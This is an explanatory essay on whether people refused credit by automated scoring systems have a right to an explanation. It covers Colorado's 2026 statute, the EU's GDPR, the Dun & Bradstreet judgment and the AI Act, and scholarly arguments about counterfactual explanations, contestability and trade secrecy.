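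Colorado has gone further than federal law in some respects. In May 2026, its governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced a broader AI law from 2024. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including loan decisions, even if a person has the final say. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A lawsuit by the company x.AI that was pending in May could delay the law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

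A lender must announce its use of such a system before the decision. Within 30 days of refusing someone, it must send:

- a description of the decision, in plain language, and of the part the system played in it
- instructions for requesting more information, such as the system's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the applicant's rights and how to use them.

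The applicant can have incorrect data corrected, but not an opinion, prediction or score. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and know the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not simply accept that output.

None of these provisions requires the lender to tell her what would have changed the result. A creditor doesn't need to send a separate Colorado notice if its federal notice also meets the state's requirements. A federal notice that only lists four reasons wouldn't meet them, because it wouldn't describe the system's role or her right to a review.

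The details depend on the attorney general's rules. A draft from August required the principal reasons for the outcome and disallowed general references to "internal policies", according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The state has since adopted its rules, which cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2 December 2026).

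The law also excludes tools that a person uses only to summarise or draft information for human review. It may therefore not cover a language model that only helps an employee draft refusal letters, but it would still cover the scoring system whose decisions those letters explain.

### The European dispute over a right to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. Article 22 allows them to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't mention an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, in the preamble. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

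Legal scholars disagreed about whether these passages created a right to an explanation. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed for automated decisions. Andrew Selbst (one of Barocas's co-authors) and Julia Powles argued the same year that the right to meaningful information amounted to a right to an explanation. Scholars also debated whether an explanation had to cover the particular decision or only the model. According to Barocas and colleagues, the EU's data-protection working party concluded that the regulation required, at a minimum, explanations of specific decisions.

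A credit agency could tell a refused applicant that it had only computed a score and that the lender had made the decision, but the lender might not know how the agency had computed the score. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that computing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily.

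The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main dispute on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose more.

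An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK needed much more, including the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the other information was accurate.

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result, including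 why that result differed from the favourable one it had reported to CK.

The judgment narrows the gap that Wachter and colleagues saw in European law in 2017. CK is entitled to understand which data the agency used, and under a separate part of Article 15 she can obtain the data and check them.

### What the judgment leaves open about "what if" statements

The Court also mentioned something very like a counterfactual explanation. It wrote that, for profiling of this kind, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell a person how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result.

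This permits such explanations but does not require them. The word "could" leaves the decision to the national court, which might also accept another kind of explanation or find this kind insufficient in a particular case.

The Court did not specify which variations a company should describe. Our applicant's lender could tell her any of the following:

- With a salary of $100,000 and the same savings, you would have been approved.
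- With savings of $30,000 and the same salary, you would have been approved.
- With a salary of $85,000 and the savings that would have come with it, you would have been approved.

All three describe variations in her data. The judgment doesn't require the company to choose the smallest change, one she could make, or one that would expose discrimination. It also doesn't settle how many changes the company must describe.

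The Court didn't explicitly settle what stays fixed either, but its reasoning favours the fixed-inputs reading. It referred to the data taken into account, which are the recorded inputs, and to the procedure "actually applied". The claim about a salary of $85,000 depends on an assumption that our applicant saves 30% of any extra pay. That assumption isn't in the lender's model, so it isn't part of the procedure that produced her refusal. The Court also held that the main purpose of the right is to help people give their point of view and contest the decision, and knowing how the model treats the file is more useful for that. Still, a company that varied several related inputs together, and explained that it had done so, might also satisfy a national court.

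Even the meaning of "result" is uncertain, because the Court's example of a result is a credit profile. If an agency computes our applicant's score and a separate lender sets the threshold, the agency could truthfully tell her that another $1,000 in savings would have added 5,000 points. She would learn how savings affect her score, but not that she needed another 25,000 points to get the loan.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules member states must apply from 20 November 2026, adds further rights. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a person to review it. These rights cover more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the processing doesn't have to be solely automated.

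Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness, but applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so applicants relying on Article 86 may need to check which date applies to their case. Neither law specifies which "what if" statements a lender must give.

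### Which mistakes an explanation can expose

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine whether such statements would help people contest decisions. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, not prove that there was an error.

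An applicant who contests a decision suspects a mistake, and the lender may prefer that she not find it. A counterfactual explanation helps her with some kinds of mistake but not others.

Huang and Grote's main example of discrimination is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. To contest a rejection, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also need to show that his disorder had lowered his result and had little bearing on the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help him show this, but another applicant with the same explanation might have no such reports.

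Sometimes the counterfactual is enough on its own, as in "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". But a search for the smallest change may never find it. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if the extra year is a smaller change. This seems right, because the employer chooses how to measure the size of a change, and that choice has nothing to do with whether race is allowed to affect hiring.

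The facts most useful for contesting a decision, such as race or age, are often ones a person can't change. Huang and Grote therefore conclude that we can't expect a counterfactual explanation that helps someone contest a decision to provide recourse as well.

Ruling out discrimination can require many explanations. A lender that refused a non-white woman might also have refused her if she were white, or if she were a man, but accepted her if she were a white man. Two characteristics give three combinations of changes to check, and ten give 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value. A model can also discriminate through a substitute for race, which these checks would miss. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records used in lending can act as such substitutes, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (November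 2026).

A different kind of mistake occurs when a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient, Yaojun, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he had eaten meat. Vegan diets can be low in iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. The explanation shows him which pattern to challenge, but he needs to know about iron, anaemia and his own condition to challenge it.

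Our applicant might find this easier. Suppose she had $30,000 in savings until last month, when she used $5,000 of it to pay off a debt. If the lender tells her that savings of $30,000 would have been enough, she can argue that her lower balance isn't a sign of financial trouble. If it tells her that a salary of $100,000 would have been enough, she has no reason to mention the debt.

Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its records show too much debt relative to her income. The figure may be out of date, or a clerk may have mistyped it. She would notice the error if the bank told her to reduce her ratio to a level she had already reached, but the bank might tell her to change a different input instead. Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants their records and asking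 them to confirm that the details are correct.

Letting applicants see their files is clearly better for finding most data errors. If the bank has overlooked Aisha's second account, she can see this in her file, whichever counterfactual explanation the bank would have chosen. But if the bank used the wrong formula to calculate her ratio from correct figures, she would need to see the calculated ratio as well as her income and debts to find the mistake.

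### Who chooses what the applicant learns

If many statements about a refusal are true, the lender decides which ones the applicant hears. Barocas and colleagues argue that partial explanations therefore give lenders a new kind of power, although these explanations are meant to return some power to applicants. A lender can choose which inputs to mention, how to measure distance and even which outcome to describe.

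Suppose the two-input lender charges 12% interest on loans to people who score at least 225,000, and 8% to those who score at least 250,000. It truthfully tells our applicant that $5,000 more in savings would have got her a loan, but doesn't mention that $10,000 more would have got her the 8% rate. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could describe the loan that earns it the most. An applicant who hears about only one loan may think it is the only one available.

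Even a well-meaning lender would have to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to tell her which change would suit her. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her choices. They suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they select explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to act in applicants' best interests when explaining decisions, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

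Huang and Grote propose letting applicants change their own details, submit them to the model a limited number of times, and see the results. Behm could try a better personality test score, and then a different race. Applicants know their own circumstances, so they can test suspicions that the lender would never think of or would prefer not to raise.

People may not know what to ask, though. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing documents that list the inputs that matter most on average, and case workers who know the law, the model and earlier complaints. This would cost far more than an automatically generated sentence, and they caution against treating counterfactual explanations alone as a cheap solution.

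### The cost to secrecy

Letting applicants query a model can reveal how it works. Suppose our applicant knows that the lender uses a weighted sum of salary and savings, and she can ask for ten decisions. She keeps her salary at $75,000 and tests savings between $25,000 and $45,000, halving the range each time. After five queries, she knows that the minimum savings she needed was between $29,375 and $30,000. She then keeps her savings at $25,000 and tests salaries between $75,000 and $115,000 in the same way. After five more queries, she knows that the minimum salary she needed was between $98,750 and $100,000. She can now work out that a dollar of savings counts for about five times as much as a dollar of salary.

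She could learn the same thing from a letter with two exact counterfactual explanations, one for each input. Barocas and colleagues warn that varied explanations and interactive tools may eventually reveal enough to reconstruct a model, and they expect firms to resist them for this reason. Reconstructing a model with hundreds of inputs would take many more queries, but applicants could share their answers, so limiting each person's queries may not protect the model.

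Huang and Grote accept that limiting queries makes people less likely to find what they need, and would set the limit according to what is at stake. They also worry that privileged people may be better placed to game a model using what they learn about it, which could increase inequality. The answers to queries may also reveal sensitive information.

Colorado and the EU differ on who decides whether a company may withhold a trade secret from an applicant. In Colorado, the company can withhold it if it tells the applicant that it is doing so. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how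 much the applicant may see.

An authority with access to the model could also run the applicant's queries for her. It could test every combination of race and sex, or a hundred different salaries, and keep the formula secret by telling her only whether it had found grounds for a review. But she would first have to persuade the authority to take up her case, and it would know less than she does about which changes to try.
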